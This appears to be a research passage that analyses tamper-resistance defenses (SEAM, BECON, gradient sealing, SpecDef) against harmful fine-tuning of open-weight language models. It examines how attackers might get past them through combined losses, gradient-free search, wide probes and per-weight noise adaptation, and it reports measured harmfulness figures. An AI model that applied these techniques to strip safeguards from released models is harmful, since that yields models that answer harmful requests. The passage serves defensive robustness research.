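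Wang and colleagues ran a slightly similar test, adding random noise to the attacker's gradients, and the noise made little difference to either harmfulness or ability. This suggests that the trap doesn't depend on the attacker following the gradient exactly. The test is only weak evidence about gradient-free search, though, because a single two-point estimate of the gradient in a model with billions of weights is almost entirely noise.

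### Scoring two goals at once

An attacker could respond to SEAM by searching for weights that perform well on both harmful and harmless tasks. For example, an evolution strategy could score each copy of the model by its accuracy on harmful questions minus a penalty for lost general ability.

Adding the two gradients in the example gives (0.2, 0.6). A step against this sum lowers both losses, but the harmful loss falls only a fifth as fast as it would if the attacker ignored the harmless data. For two gradients of length 1 with similarity c, it falls 1 + c times as fast, so the attacker needs roughly five times as many steps at −0.8 and a hundred times as many at −0.99. SEAM could therefore slow this attack severely, but it can block it completely only if the gradients are exactly opposed (c = −1), when no small step lowers both losses.

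This escape doesn't depend on avoiding gradients, since anyone can add two losses and run backpropagation on the sum. Wang and colleagues tried this, giving the harmless loss a weight of up to 0.2 relative to the harmful loss. The defended model's harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4, and its ability recovered only slightly, from 42.7% to 44.6%. In another test, where 20% of the training examples were harmful and the rest harmless, harmfulness reached 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model, and ability stayed at about 51%.

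The second result is more impressive because the harmful behavior didn't return even though the harmless data protected the model from collapse, as expected. However, each test used a single learning rate, and the argument above predicts slow progress on the combined objective rather than none. Wang and colleagues list attacks that preserve the model's abilities as an open question.

A gradient-free search can use scores that backpropagation can't, such as a rule that rejects any copy of the model whose general ability falls below a threshold. This may not matter much, because backpropagation can use a weighted sum of losses to nearly the same effect. It would compute the gradient of that sum exactly, while a gradient-free search would have to estimate a weak downhill direction from much noisier measurements.

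### Flat regions

BECON, by Nguyen and colleagues, raises the condition number and also surrounds the released weights with a plateau. During training, it simulates one step of fixed length down the harmful gradient and penalizes any fall in the harmful loss, giving more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. For a short step, the fall is about the step length times the gradient's length, so the penalty pushes the gradient toward zero.

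Most of the benefit seems to come from the plateau. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on math problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in. Afterwards, a moderation model flagged 23.9% of the ordinary model's answers to harmful prompts. Raising the condition number alone lowered this to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%.

The protection weakened when the attacker controlled everything and trained only on harmful data. The table gives the share of answers flagged as harmful after different numbers of passes through the data.

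| Defense | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 had a similar effect, increasing BECON's share from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. The attacker eventually left the plateau using ordinary gradients, so those gradients must have kept some useful signal.

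The small gradient is accurate here too, because the harmful loss is nearly flat close to the released weights. Narrow probes would show the same flatness. In the two-point formula, progress per step depends on the square of the gradient's length, so a gradient one-tenth as long gives one-hundredth of the progress if the curvature stays the same.

The gradient-sealing defense of Li, Wang and colleagues creates a similar plateau. A unit whose input is far below zero still outputs zero after a small change, so the loss stays flat until a change is large enough to push the input above zero.

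### Whether a wide radius can see past a trap

The best argument for gradient-free search against a plateau is that a wide probe can reach past its edge. Take the loss

L(w) = −exp(−(w − 5)²/2)

which is almost flat near w = 0 and has a well at w = 5. The slope at zero is about −0.00002, and a probe with a radius of 0.1 gives nearly the same value. A probe with a radius of 3 measures the loss at 3, on the side of the well, and at −3, on the flat part. It gives a slope of −0.023, more than a thousand times as large, and points toward the well. The same could happen with a trap like SEAM's, if the two gradients were opposed only in a small region around the released weights.

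This works much less well with billions of weights. Adding noise of radius 0.001 to each of 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 84, but that movement is spread over all directions, so the model moves only about 0.001 along any one chosen direction. If the edge of the plateau is 3 away in one particular direction, a random probe would need noise of radius about 3 on every weight to reach it, which would destroy the model.

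Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further than the random probes do. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so one step at a rate of 0.00002 can move a model of this size by as much as 1.7 in a single direction. Such a step would probably jump over any trap narrow enough for the probes to average away, so a trap that stops fine-tuning is probably too wide for the probes.

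SEAM's trap seems to extend beyond the immediate area around the released weights. The model's ability kept falling as the learning rate rose to 0.0001, and harmfulness never recovered at the higher rates. If the gradients had been opposed only very close to the released weights, the larger steps should have moved past that region and produced a harmful model that still worked.

The argument does not apply when the defense obstructs every weight separately. If a defender rounded each weight, as in the first worked example, noise of a suitable radius would push many weights across a rounding step at once, and the probe would recover the underlying slope at any model size. The argument also depends on the solution lying in one particular direction. If good solutions surround the released weights on many sides, as Gan and Isola found for undefended models, a random change could land on one without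 having to point in a specific direction.

### Learning the shape of the valley

A search could also adapt its noise to the loss. In the steep example, an evolution strategy that learned to make large changes to v and tiny ones to u would progress almost as fast as if both curvatures were 1. Covariance matrix adaptation does this by recording which combinations of changes have worked and drawing later noise in the same proportions.

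The method needs too much memory because it has to store one number for every pair of weights. A model with a billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, but its table of pairs would have about 5 × 10¹⁷ entries and take up 2 billion gigabytes, which is more than any attacker could store.

A version that needs less compute keeps one radius per weight. This would solve the steep example, where the steep direction lines up with a single weight. It would fail if the steep direction were a mixture, such as u + v, because separate radii for u and v cannot suppress movement along u + v while allowing free movement along u − v. SpecDef's steepness is mostly along mixed directions like this, which is also why Sophia and AdaHessian didn't get past it.

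A full table becomes practical if the search covers far fewer numbers. For the 40,000-number shifts that Gröger and colleagues trained, the table would have about 800 million entries and fit in roughly 3 gigabytes. The search would work only if some shift undoes the safeguard, and gradient descent on the same 40,000 numbers would probably find such a shift sooner, unless the defense also corrupts the gradients for the shifts.
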